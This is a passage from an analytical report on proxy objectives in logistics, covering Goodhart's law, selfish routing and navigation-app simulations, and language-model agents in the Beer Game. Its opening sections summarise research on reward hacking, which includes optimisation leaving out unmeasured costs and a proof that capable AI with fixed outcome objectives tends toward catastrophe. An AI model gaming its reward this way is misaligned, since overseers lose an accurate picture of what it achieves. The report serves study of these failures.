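Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, which seems too strong for logistics. Their model assumes the lower weight on unmeasured qualities, so the theorem derives the consequences of that weighting but doesn't show how large the gap is in any real system. The proof covers evaluations that measure some qualities and miss others altogether, but they present the result as covering any evaluation that combines many qualities into fewer numbers. √*x* + √*y* is a single number that includes both qualities, and a firm that maximised it would lose nothing.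 Freight bills and overtime are both in dollars, so a firm that collects the data can add them up.

Wang and Huang describe their theorem as an instance of a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift effort towards those that are easy to measure.

Wang and Huang add that the problem grows as agents use more tools, because the tools can also interact in pairs. Going from five tools to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45, and evaluators may not add measures that quickly. This is a reasonable worry about logistics products in which one agent buys freight and another books the dock, if their operators score each agent separately. Measuring total delivered cost would catch much of the interaction without a separate test for each pair.

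### How far to push a proxy

In the example, the right place to stop is 50, which we can work out because we have the formula for true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, whose designers cannot write down everything they want. The paper concludes that developers need to limit how hard they optimise such systems.

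Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. They also say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The catastrophe result depends on a vast space of possible strategies, so it transfers poorly to a freight router, which chooses from a list of trips. The table matches their more modest finding that some optimisation can be better than none or the maximum.

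A dock is also much easier to observe than human preferences in general. Its manager can count overtime hours and waiting trucks as the firm moves more freight onto the new software, and may well notice when conditions start to get worse. But if nobody outside the warehouse looks at those counts, the people who decide how far to push the router won't know.

### Omission and the other forms of Goodhart's law

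Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its aim once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four types. The table compares them with the omission described so far in this section, using hypothetical freight examples.

| Form | What goes wrong | Freight example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also selects lucky errors | The cheapest of fifty estimated plans is often one whose cost the model underestimated |
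| Extremal | Optimisation leaves the range in which the measure worked | A model that learned driving times from daytime trips misjudges a 4 a.m. departure |
| Causal | Acting on a pattern changes the pattern | Records show quick unloading at 10 a.m., so the router sends everyone at 10 a.m. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A warehouse that wants low recorded detention checks trucks in late, so the clock starts late |
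| Omission | Raising the measure uses up something valuable that it leaves out | The router fills the dock's spare hours to save freight |

Regressional errors usually shrink a gain without reversing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this type of error the easiest to beat because a statistician can correct for it. If savings and errors both follow a normal distribution, and the true savings have three times the variance of the errors, a plan that appears to save $400 more than the average plan will, on average, save $300 more.

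A proxy can be perfectly accurate and still leave out a cost. In the square-root example, the firm measures *x* without error, nobody cheats, and the formula for true value never changes. Value falls because freight efficiency and slack compete for the same 100 units. Better rate data or a better model of driving times would only help the router reach *x* = 100 sooner. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly interprets the research on reward hacking as showing that the gap comes from the proxy rather than the optimiser's intent, and widens with more optimisation.

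Manheim and Garrabrant discuss goals with several causes, of which the metric tracks only some, and treat the missing cause as an additional source of error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, the optimiser pushes down a missing attribute that shares resources with the proxy, rather than leaving it to vary at random.

The types can also overlap. A freight saving is a real saving while the dock has spare capacity, but once the dock is full, the same saving comes with a queue. The omission then shows up as an extremal failure, and *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. McKean illustrates the problem with a joke about a motorcycle policeman who judged his own speed by how fast he was closing in on a speeding car. When the car suddenly accelerated away, he concluded that his motorcycle had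 stopped and got off to check it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an extremal failure in current language models. Early in training, high scores reflect real quality, but strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data. More varied training data could reduce this failure, but it would not help a freight router whose objective has no term for the dock.

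A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the intermediate state, the policy with the highest average reward may be to stay there permanently. Similarly, if routing software were rewarded for full trailers as a means to cheap transport, it might hold every load until the trailer is full.

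### How the missing cost varies

Recent mathematical work describes the gap between a proxy and a goal statistically, as

*M* = *G* + ξ

where *M* is the proxy, *G* the goal and ξ the discrepancy. For a router, *M* could be a plan's freight saving, *G* its total saving, and ξ the cost it moves to the dock. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the problem is mild if ξ follows a normal distribution. It becomes serious if extreme values of ξ are much more common than extreme values of *G*. Among the plans with the highest freight savings, a higher saving then goes with a lower total saving.

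That work assumed that *G* and ξ are independent, which is unlikely at a dock. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and defines four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the goal still reaches its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy falls to zero. In the weak case, the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

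Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when the goal and the discrepancy are normally distributed, the outcome is benign as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If every extra $100 of freight saving adds $30 of dock cost on average, choosing plans by freight saving still works. If it adds $125, further freight savings raise the total cost. Their condition rules out the second case, but a congested dock might not meet it.

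Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which large discrepancies tend to accompany small values of the goal. In one version of the model, doubling the minimum proxy score cuts the expected value of the goal to about a quarter. Because they built this relationship into the example, it proves that optimising a proxy can ruin the goal but not that this is common. Docks might be at risk because most plans add little to a queue, but a few jam the yard for a day. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how often such extreme discrepancies occur in practice.

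### When leaving out the dock does little harm

The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for resources, but sometimes they don't. If the firm funds 50 units of slack from a separate budget that the router can't use, true value keeps rising, from 12.07 at *x* = 25 to 17.07 at *x* = 100. The location of Lange and Daduna's production centre was a case of this kind.

Cutting the freight bill can also reduce the omitted cost. For example, a router that fills a trailer with a single product to save freight also happens to save the unloading crew some time. Wang and Huang's model excludes such by-products because each quality in it depends only on the effort the agent puts into that quality.

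Ample slack delays the harm. Suppose that slack beyond 25 units is worth nothing to the dock, so the slack term in *V* = √*x* + √*y* stays at 5 once *y* reaches 25. The four splits in the first table are then worth 10, 12.07, 13.66 and 10. A firm could triple its freight efficiency and see only improvement. The whole loss comes in the final step, so a successful trial is even less informative than before.

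Routers may also stop well short of the extreme. The theorem requires a system that can get arbitrarily close to the best possible score, while real routers are limited by delivery windows, contracts and the number of trucks. If these limits held *x* at 60 in the original example, the firm would get 14.07, almost the maximum. But this protection is accidental, because a faster solver or wider delivery windows would move the plan further along the same curve without any change to the objective.

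People can also revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can keep gaining if she regularly switches the proxy to the attributes that currently matter most, which in the square-root example means rewarding freight efficiency up to 50 and then stopping. The guarantee requires a system that wastes no resources and changes the world only a little between reviews. The designer must also know which attributes matter most, so someone has to monitor the receiving dock. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a system that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, which is the idea behind side-effect penalties.

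### The case for local objectives

McKean defended local decisions mainly on the grounds that nobody can consider everything at once. A company could spend the same money on pianos, gumdrops or overhead cranes, he wrote, but no purchasing agent compares them all before signing a cheque. Similarly, routing problems are already hard to solve, and adding crews, doors and yard space makes them harder.

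Dividing the work need not lead to a worse plan if the parts interact only through a shared budget. The best plan for the whole firm must then also be the best plan for each part, given its share, because otherwise the firm could improve that part without touching the others. Once the firm has allotted 50 units to freight, a transport manager who looks only at freight makes the choice that is best for the firm. Marshall (1953) proved, for a simple case, the theorem behind a rule for allocating scarce resources that Hitch had discussed. At a dock, however, trucks interact hour by hour, so giving each department an annual budget does not remove the interaction.

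Local objectives also make it easier to hold people responsible. A transport manager can control the freight bill, but if the firm also judges her on receiving costs, her results depend partly on how well somebody else runs the warehouse, and a bad month may lead to an argument about whose fault it was.

When the supplier and receiver are separate companies, private information is probably the strongest reason the receiver's costs are hard to include in the router's objective. The receiver knows which crew is short-staffed on Monday and which loads take longest to unload. It may not want to share its labour costs with a supplier it will be negotiating prices with next month. A router that works from old or guessed figures could send trucks when the receiver is least able to unload them.

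Uncertainty about the receiving cost is still a weak reason to leave it out. In the square-root example, a planner who values slack at twice its true worth chooses *x* = 20 and gets 13.42. A planner who values it at half its true worth also gets 13.42. Both lose 5%, while a planner who ignores slack loses 29%.

McKean favoured local choices where an internal price could align them with the larger aim. The US military had begun to charge its units for clothing, printing and sea transport. He thought this worked for clothing, because people who pay for their clothes from an allowance look after them about as carefully as the Defense Department would like. He did not recommend it for rifles and hand grenades, where a unit trying to save its allowance might make choices its commanders would regret.

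## When many routers share the same capacity: theory and traffic simulations

In the examples so far, one router planned all the freight, and its objective left out a cost. A large distribution centre may receive goods from dozens of suppliers, each with its own routing software. Even if every router counts the time its own trucks spend waiting, total waiting time can be higher than necessary, because each truck also delays other companies' trucks and no router counts that delay.

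Transport researchers have studied this problem since the 1950s. Their theory applies to docks and any other shared capacity where delay depends on the number of users, but nearly all the evidence comes from cars and navigation apps.

### Equilibrium and optimum at two receiving sites

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes traffic as being at equilibrium when no driver could get a quicker trip by switching routes while everyone else keeps to theirs. All the routes in use between the same two points then take the same time, and no unused route is quicker. The system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time across all drivers, even if some of them could get a quicker trip by switching.

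The standard example of the difference goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. In a freight version, trucks can deliver to either of two receiving sites. Site A is far away but never has a queue, so a delivery there always costs 1. Site B is close but has few doors, and a delivery there costs *x*, the share of all trucks that use it. If 60% of trucks go to B, each delivery there costs 0.6.

As long as any truck still goes to A, B is cheaper. Each router therefore sends its trucks to B until all of them are there, and each pays 1. The average cost over both sites is

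(1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*²

which is lowest at *x* = ½, where it equals ¾.

| Share of trucks at B | Cost of a delivery to A | Cost of a delivery to B | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 50% (optimum) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 100% (equilibrium) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the average cost is the same as if site B had never opened. The optimum leaves no truck worse off than at equilibrium, since costs are unchanged for trucks at A and halved for those at B. But it won't last without some form of control, because any truck at A could halve its cost by going to B.

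One more truck at B pays *x* itself. It also slows the trucks already there, which adds another *x* to their combined cost, so the total rises by 2*x*. The optimum is where 2*x* equals 1, the cost of using A, but a router that counts only its own truck keeps going until *x* equals 1. (A charge equal to the second *x*, called a congestion price, would bring the two into line.)

### How an extra road can slow everyone down

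The mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding capacity can make the equilibrium worse. Suppose trucks can take a northern or a southern route from a factory to a distribution centre. On the northern route, the first leg takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of trucks on it, and the second leg always takes 1 hour. The southern route has the same legs in the opposite order. Half the trucks take each route, so each trip takes 1.5 hours.

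The local authority then builds a link that takes no time to drive, from the end of the first northern leg to the start of the last southern leg. A truck can now use both traffic-dependent legs. Neither can take more than an hour, so this is never slower than using one of the fixed legs. All the trucks take this route, both legs fill up, and every trip lasts 2 hours. No single truck would save time by going back to its old route, because that would also take 1 + 1 = 2 hours.

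Roughgarden and Tardos, who give the example with these numbers, also describe a physical version in which a weight hangs from strings and springs. Cutting one of the taut strings makes the weight rise.

In freight, the new link could be software. If a better solver finds a cheap combination of trips that nobody could find before, and every supplier buys that solver, their shipments may all end up on the same two busy legs.

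### The 4/3 bound and the busy dock

In both examples the equilibrium costs 4/3 as much as the optimum. Computer scientists call the worst such ratio the price of anarchy. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any shape, provided that:

- the delay on each road or site is a linear function of the traffic there, *ax* + *b*;
- each user is too small to affect the delay noticeably;
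- all the traffic has to travel, so nobody cancels a trip.

The bound means that if delays rise gently, coordination can cut total delay by at most a quarter. That might not be worth the effort of getting competing suppliers to share their plans.

This reassurance does not hold when delays rise more steeply. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that under weak conditions the worst case can occur with only a few parallel routes, often just two. If the delay for a delivery to site B is *x*⁴ instead of *x*, all the trucks still go there at equilibrium, and each has a delay of 1. The optimum sends about 67% of them to B, with an average delay of 0.46, so the equilibrium delay is more than twice as long.

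Queues are worse still. As Kingman's approximation showed, the wait at a dock grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%, and no straight line stays above a curve like that. Roughgarden worked out the price of anarchy for sites where trucks arrive at random, unloading times also vary at random, and the average time at the site is 1/(capacity − arrivals). It is

½ × [1 + √(1/(1 − *u*))]

where *u* is the total traffic as a share of the smallest site's capacity. The result is 1.62 at 80%, 2.08 at 90% and 2.74 at 95%, with no upper limit as *u* approaches 100%.

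The 90% figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose site B can unload 2.5 trucks an hour and 2.25 arrive. If they all go to B, each spends an average of 1/(2.5 − 2.25) = 4 hours there. Site A has no queue, but using it takes 4 hours of extra driving and unloading. No truck gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The average time is lowest when about a quarter of the trucks go to A. Those trucks still take 4 hours, but the time at B falls to 1 hour 16 minutes, and the average over all trucks is 1 hour 55 minutes.

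This example uses the worst possible distance for site A. If A took 1.5 hours instead, the equilibrium would take 35% more time than the optimum, which is close to the linear bound. The inefficiency at a busy dock can therefore be far above the bound, but it isn't always.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, however delay rises with traffic, the total delay at equilibrium is never more than the best plan would produce with twice as much traffic. This limit is of little use for a group of docks that already runs above half its capacity, because no plan could serve twice as many trucks.

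### When routers react to old information

An equilibrium assumes that traffic settles down, but routers that all react to the same live data might prevent that. In a hypothetical example, two docks can each unload 4 trucks an hour, and 6 trucks an hour arrive in total. An even split would produce no queue in a steady-flow model. But every hour the docks publish their queue lengths, and all the routers send their trucks to the dock with the shorter queue.

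At 8 a.m. dock A has one truck waiting and dock B has none, so all six trucks go to B, and two are still waiting there at 9 a.m. By then A is empty, so the next six go to A. The routers keep switching docks all day, and each hour ends with two trucks waiting at one dock and none at the other. If only a third of the trucks went to the dock with the shorter published queue and the rest split evenly, the busier dock would receive four an hour and the queues would disappear.

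Krall (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, found a more severe version in a model of two roads. Short delays in the traffic information did no harm, but when the delay passed a threshold, traffic swung back and forth between the roads in growing waves until both were congested. Averaging the information over a long enough period or giving it to fewer drivers could prevent this. In the dynamic model in *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020), real-time routing can also make the network more fragile.

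*Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing* (2025) simulated self-driving vehicles and found a different failure. Reacting quickly to a blocked road can be worse than not reacting. Vehicles that waited at blocked roads took 36 seconds on average to finish their trips. Vehicles that looked for another route, but kept no memory of earlier blockages, took 105 seconds and recalculated their routes nearly ten times each. Vehicles with memory but no reactive rerouting took 32 seconds. Commercial software presumably remembers closed roads, so it is unlikely to produce an effect this large.

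### A stable pattern with a queue outside

Traffic can also settle into a stable but bad state. In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) modelled an app that tells some drivers which of two roads is currently faster, while other drivers have fixed habits. They proved that traffic on the two roads always converges to one stable pattern, without the lasting oscillations seen in the models with delayed information. However, some vehicles may never get onto the roads.

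In the main example, a short road can carry 900 vehicles an hour and a longer one 1,800, which is more than enough for the 2,100 vehicles an hour that want to travel. A third of the drivers without the app take the short road. If drivers with the app follow it closely, the short road fills up once they make up about 15% of all drivers. When their share is above about 42%, the paper's formulas give a flow of about 1,285 vehicles an hour towards the short road, while the longer road runs at less than half its capacity. The short road can't take about 385 of those vehicles each hour, so the queue on the access road grows without limit.

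The app doesn't correct this because it compares only driving times, which are about seven minutes on both roads, and leaves out the wait to get onto the short road. Here too, the system boundary is in the wrong place, although the app's times are correct for everything inside it.

Toso and colleagues also ran 15-minute simulations of individual vehicles. The short road again filled up and traffic built up on the access road, although the queue levelled off. When app use was high, total travel time on the two roads fell because fewer vehicles got onto them. Anyone who measured only those roads would have seen an improvement and missed the queue on the access road, much as the port terminals that timed trucks from the gate missed the queue outside.

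With only 1,500 vehicles an hour, no such queue formed. For drivers who followed the app closely, average travel time was lowest when about 28% of them had it, so the app was useful up to that point.

### Four navigation services in three Italian cities

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) tested routes from real products in simulated traffic. They requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom's service, and used GPS records to estimate where people drive in Florence, Milan and Rome. They then simulated each city's morning peak traffic with an open-source simulator.

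The researchers raised the share of vehicles that followed a service from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They repeated each run ten times with different vehicles following the service, in both light and heavy traffic. The remaining vehicles took the simulator's fastest route with random errors, to imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly.

The researchers measured concentration by counting the road segments that at least one vehicle used. This number rose by up to about 1% at low adoption, then fell as more drivers followed the services' routes.

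| City | Fall in road segments used at full adoption, heavy traffic | CO₂ at full adoption, light traffic | CO₂ in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8% to 14.3% | 2.2% to 5% lower | Lowest at 70% to 80% adoption |
| Milan | 3.8% to 6.9% | 6.6% to 11.1% lower | 19% to 22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; Bing Maps and Mapbox do best at 60% to 70% |
| Rome | 9.7% to 14.3% | From 3.7% lower to 2.4% higher | Lowest at 20% to 70% adoption, depending on the service; four of the six options later exceed the level without apps, by up to 9.1% |

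The services clearly help in Milan and in most light traffic. In Rome they help until too many people use them. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on which roads receive the extra vehicles. In Florence and Milan the services sent traffic to major roads with spare capacity, while in Rome they sent it to roads that were already busy.

The researchers also ran the experiment on an artificial grid of streets. With a single stream of vehicles, concentration increased but emissions kept falling. When they added a second stream that crossed the first, emissions stopped falling at high adoption because the two streams competed for the same junctions.

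TomTom's eco-routing, which balances travel time against fuel use, followed the same pattern as the others. Each driver's route accounted for that driver's own fuel, but not for the fuel other drivers burned in the resulting congestion. Adding a waiting-time term to each supplier's router could fail at a shared dock for the same reason.

Some features of the design probably affect the size of these results. The simulator deliberately varied the comparison drivers' routes by multiplying the expected time on each road by a random factor of up to five. Their routes were therefore likely to become less varied when they switched to an app, although the results were similar with maximum factors of three and seven. The GPS data also came from only 2% to 5% of registered vehicles.

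More importantly, the researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic rather than live conditions. Cornacchia and colleagues think the true effect is probably larger, because apps and drivers keep reacting to each other. But a live app can also steer drivers away from a jam that the simulated app would have sent them into, so the simulations could either underestimate or overestimate the effect.

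Other simulations are more favourable. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut travel time by an average of 6.5% and CO₂ by 1.7%. Google has an obvious interest in that result, but it is compatible with the Milan result.

### Residential streets

Complaints about navigation apps usually concern side streets. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a 2016 *Washington Post* report on homeowners at odds with Waze and a 2017 *New York Times* report on apps that brought traffic jams to quiet neighbourhoods. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) uses newspaper articles to describe conflicts between app users and residents, parents, truck drivers and local authorities. Such reports are good evidence that people noticed a problem, but weak evidence of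 its size, because some of the drivers would have found the shortcut anyway.

In the Italian simulations, traffic shifted the other way, towards highways and main roads. These make up about 6% of the road network, but their share of emissions in Florence rose from 17.6% to 36.3% as adoption of one TomTom service rose from zero to 100%. Milan and Rome had smaller increases. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Drivers have most reason to leave a main road when an accident or roadworks blocks it, and the simulations excluded such events. Italian cities also restrict traffic in central areas, and the services already follow those rules.

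Coordination doesn't necessarily protect side streets. Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021), in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, simulated about 19 million daily trips in the San Francisco Bay Area under three plans. In the first, each driver took their own quickest route. The second minimised total travel time, and the third minimised total fuel use.

In San Jose, residential streets carried 4% of the miles driven under the first plan, 5% under the second and 11% under the third. Delay on those streets fell from 62 vehicle-hours to 41 when the plan minimised travel time, but rose to 900 when it minimised fuel. The fuel plan also doubled the share of schools near busy roads from 9%. It used the least fuel of the three, as intended, but its objective had no term for schools or residents.

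### What people have measured

All the figures for traffic, emissions and delay in this section so far come from simulations. Cornacchia and colleagues explain that real experiments are difficult because a company that runs a trial can track its own users but not the other drivers they affect. They add that nobody can repeat the same morning without the app, and that a citywide trial would need drivers' consent and the authorities' help.

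One of the few measurements comes from San Francisco's SFpark parking pilot, which introduced demand-based prices and live guidance to free spaces. Drivers' average search time fell by 43%, according to *Reducing Street Parking Search Time via Smart Assignment Strategies* (2025). A parking space is more like a dock door than a road is, because it holds one vehicle at a time. But the city introduced both measures together, so the 43% can't be credited to better information alone.

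Field trials of coordinated routing from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the recent studies named here are simulations. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) tests a system called CityNav on New York's road network. The paper's maps show less congestion in the busiest areas with CityNav than with a standard shortest-path method. That method is easy to beat because it isn't designed to spread vehicles out. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing*, full coordination brought travel times close to those on unblocked roads.

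A lower total delay can hide large differences between users. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) examined several ways of coordinating self-driving fleets, using taxi demand on the road networks of three real cities. Delays differed between neighbourhoods under every type of coordination. The gap grew with demand, and it was larger when the researchers grouped trips by origin than by destination. A coordinated dock schedule could similarly reduce total waiting while making the same few suppliers wait every week.

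### What carries over to freight

Suppliers who share a dock, like drivers who share a road, have little reason to consider the delays they cause each other. Buying software from different vendors may not reduce those delays much. In the Italian study, routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average, even though the companies used different data and methods. Freight routers that use the same weather, traffic and spot-price data could likewise choose the same cheap hour, and so could agents that order stock based on the same sales forecast. None of these studies measured whether that happens at docks.

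Freight has fewer and larger users than road traffic, which usually reduces the loss. When a supplier with half the trucks at site B sends another one, half of the added delay falls on its own trucks. Suppose *n* suppliers of equal size use the two sites in Pigou's example, and each minimises the combined cost of its own trucks. At equilibrium, the share of trucks that go to B is *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Number of suppliers | Share of trucks at B | Average cost |
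|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.92 |
| Very many | 100% | 1 |

Two suppliers come close to the optimum without talking to each other, but this depends on two conditions that freight may not meet. First, each supplier must be able to divide its trucks between the sites. If large users must each send everything by a single route, the worst ratio for linear delays rises to 2.5, even when they are all the same size. Second, the suppliers must care about waiting. Detention fees cover only a small part of what carriers lose, so a supplier that hires outside carriers may ignore most of the delay to its own freight.

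The biggest difference from road traffic is that a receiver can require appointments, offering four slots an hour and refusing a fifth truck. A router that finds 8 a.m. full has to choose another time, so the suppliers no longer all react at once to the same empty dock. This limits the queue but doesn't guarantee the best plan. If the last 8 a.m. slot would save one supplier $10 and another $100, the supplier saving $10 can still get it by booking first.

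Contracts slow the reaction further. Many suppliers are committed to particular carriers, and they usually have to deliver to the site named on the order. They face a choice like Pigou's between hours of the day rather than between sites. Only some of the freight can move when a price or forecast changes, which should dampen the swings Krall describes, but a queue may still form. In Toso and colleagues' two-road example, the short road filled up when only about 15% of drivers were following the app.

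## Experiments with AI agents in simulated supply chains

The traffic studies covered drivers who compete for the same road at the same time. Firms in a supply chain also affect each other in sequence, because one firm's order becomes the next firm's demand. In 2026, several research groups put AI agents in charge of simulated supply chains and measured the costs to each firm and to the whole chain. The agents order stock rather than route trucks, but in a simulation researchers can improve one firm's planner and measure how the other firms' costs change, which was not possible with the detention surveys.

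### The Beer Game

Most of these experiments use the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s. A factory supplies a distributor, the distributor supplies a wholesaler, the wholesaler supplies a retailer, and the retailer sells beer to customers. Each week, each firm decides only how many cases to order from its supplier.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in a version of the beer game where an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two weeks to arrive once shipped. Each week, a firm pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1.00 for every case it owes a customer because it has run out. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The other firms see only the orders they receive, and the firms can't communicate. Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and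 8 a week after that. The agents try to keep the four firms' combined cost low.

The delays make this hard. When a firm runs short of beer, it orders more, but it stays short until the beer arrives. If it forgets what is already on the way, it orders the same cases again the next week.

### How a small change in demand grows

In the bullwhip effect, orders vary more at each step away from the customer. It can happen even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose each firm wants to hold one week's worth of stock, counting goods on order and subtracting any it owes, and it judges a week's worth by the last order it received. Each week it then orders

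last order received + (last order received − the order before that)

The first term replaces what the firm has just sold, and the bracket adjusts its stock to the new level of demand. This formula is a special case of the model that Long and colleagues analyse. In the table, customers buy 100 cases a week until demand rises to 104 in week 1.

| Week | Customers | Retailer's order | Wholesaler's order | Distributor's order | Factory's order |
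|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 108 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 104 | 104 | 116 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 104 | 104 | 100 | 132 | 100 |
| 5 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 84 | 164 |
| 6 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 108 | 36 |
| 7 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 132 |
| 8 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 100 |

Demand rose once, by 4%, but the factory raised production by 64% and then cut it to 36 cases. Longer delivery times make these swings larger, because each firm needs more stock to cover the wait. If every firm held two weeks' worth of stock, the first increase would triple at each step instead of doubling, and the factory's first raised order would be 424 cases.

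Deliveries follow orders, so the distributor's dock would receive 132 cases one week and 84 the next. Uneven ordering is therefore another possible cause of uneven arrivals, whatever software routes the trucks.

### Language models against student teams

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, each running one firm. They compared these agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game in teams. Eleven teams averaged $3,207 in costs over 20 weeks, after the researchers excluded a twelfth whose costs reached $208,920.

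| Model | Average cost with no extra help | Average cost with demand data and a spending cap | Best result against the student average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 | 50% lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | $1,063 | 67% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $652 | 80% lower |

The paper's abstract gives 67% as the best saving, but its results section reports savings of up to 80%. It is also unclear which model achieved the 80%, because the text attributes it to Qwen-3 4B while the detailed cost table shows it for Qwen2.5 3B.

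The student average is a weak benchmark because a few disastrous games pull it up. The median team paid only $1,735. GPT-5 mini with no extra help did worse than the median team, and four of the eleven teams beat Llama's best average. The agents in the third column also had help that players in the standard game don't get. Every agent saw current customer demand, and a cap limited total spending to twice the total customer demand. A real firm would have to guess that limit because it doesn't know future demand.

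Older models did badly. GPT-4o mini's average cost was $7,093, more than twice the student average, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B's was $11,743. GPT-4o mini's cost fell to $2,171 when the researchers gave it five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied. The newer models did worse with this material than with current demand alone.

### The worst runs

The researchers then ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model. Customer demand and the instructions were the same in every run.

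| Agents | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with the spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

A single GPT-5 mini run could cost more than twice the average, which a firm that saw only the average would not expect. A short trial would also understate the cost. Extending play from 20 to 25 weeks raised GPT-5 mini's average cost from $2,142 to $3,927, so the last five weeks cost about three times as much per week as the first 20.

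People can be even less reliable. Two of the six student games in the 25-week comparison each cost more than $11,000, and the researchers excluded a seventh that cost $79,879.

Long and colleagues call the instability an "agent bullwhip". The order a firm places in a given week differs between identical games, and the differences increase up the chain and over time. In the ordinary bullwhip effect, by contrast, orders swing from week to week within one game. In the Qwen runs, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely differed between games, while the distributor's and factory's differed widely. The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it.

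### Why a majority vote did not help

A common way to make a language model's answers more reliable is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for each order, but the runs still varied about as much as before. Using the median gave similar results.

They conclude that the models lack a sound ordering policy. A model that overreacts to shortages, or ignores beer already on the way, will tend to repeat the mistake in all 100 answers. This explains why voting doesn't lower the cost, but it doesn't fully explain the variation between runs. A model that always made exactly the same mistake would get the same bad result in every run. Some randomness must therefore remain after the vote, perhaps because several order sizes are almost equally common among the answers and the winner changes from run to run.

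The chain then multiplies whatever randomness is left. Under the ordering rule from the bullwhip table, a firm orders twice the last order it received minus the one before. If incoming orders vary independently from week to week, the variance of the firm's own orders is 2² + 1² = 5 times as large. Each firm also adds randomness of its own. If all four add the same amount, the paper's theorem implies that the variance of the factory's orders is at least 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 times that of the retailer's. A vote that removed 90% of the randomness at every firm would reduce the swings in orders at every firm, but the factory's variance would still be at least 156 times the retailer's.

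The theorem describes firms that follow a fixed formula, and the researchers don't claim that language models do. It shows how small inconsistencies in each agent can grow in a chain with delays.

### Training one model for all four firms

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B on the game, using a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model plays a batch of games, and the method compares decisions the same firm made in the same week across games. Suppose the distributor's costs from week 10 onwards are $200, $240, $260 and $300 in four games. The average is $250, so training makes the week-10 orders from the first two games more likely and those from the other two less likely.

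The training games used random demand, and the test used the standard jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases. Average cost fell by 40% after training, from $1,585 to $952. The worst of the 30 trained runs was cheaper than the average untrained run. No order exceeded 100 cases, even without a spending cap.

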